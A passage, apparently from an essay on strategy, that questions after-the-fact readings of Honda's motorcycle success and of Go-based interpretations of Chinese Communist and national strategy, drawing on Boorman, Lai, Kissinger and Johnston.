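In the story, Honda succeeds by a route it had not chosen in advance, though its executives did have a plan, which they replaced. Honda was also already a large and efficient producer of small motorcycles in Japan, which made the lucky discovery so valuable. Mintzberg's definition needs some care too, because an observer looking back can find a pattern in almost any successful series of decisions. Failures that followed similar improvisation seldom become case studies.

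In *The Protracted Game* (1969), Scott Boorman used Go to interpret the Chinese Communists' campaigns from 1927 to 1949. The Communists built bases in remote areas where the government was weak, much as Go players begin in the corners, and then surrounded the cities from the countryside. Mao Zedong himself had likened guerrilla bases to moves that control open space on the board in 1938.

David Lai extended the idea to present-day China in *Learning from the Stones* (2004), written for the US Army War College. He links Go to *shi*, a classical Chinese term for the potential in an arrangement of forces, and contrasts Go's patient encirclement with the chess player's pursuit of a decisive blow. Henry Kissinger popularized the contrast in *On China* (2011).

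Boorman's account fits the war partly because he knew how it ended. The Communists lost their main base in 1934 and barely survived the retreat. Japan's invasion of China and Soviet help in Manchuria, neither of which was the Communists' doing, then did much to change the balance. The Communists also had to win large conventional battles in 1948 and 1949 to turn their position into control of the country.

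The claim about national culture is even weaker. Alastair Iain Johnston found in *Cultural Realism* (1995) that Ming dynasty officials generally preferred to attack the Mongols when the Ming were strong enough. Go also flourished in Japan, but the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor was not patient encirclement. More people in China play xiangqi, a Chinese form of chess that ends in checkmate, than play Go, so a writer could just as easily use xiangqi to argue that Chinese culture favors a decisive blow.
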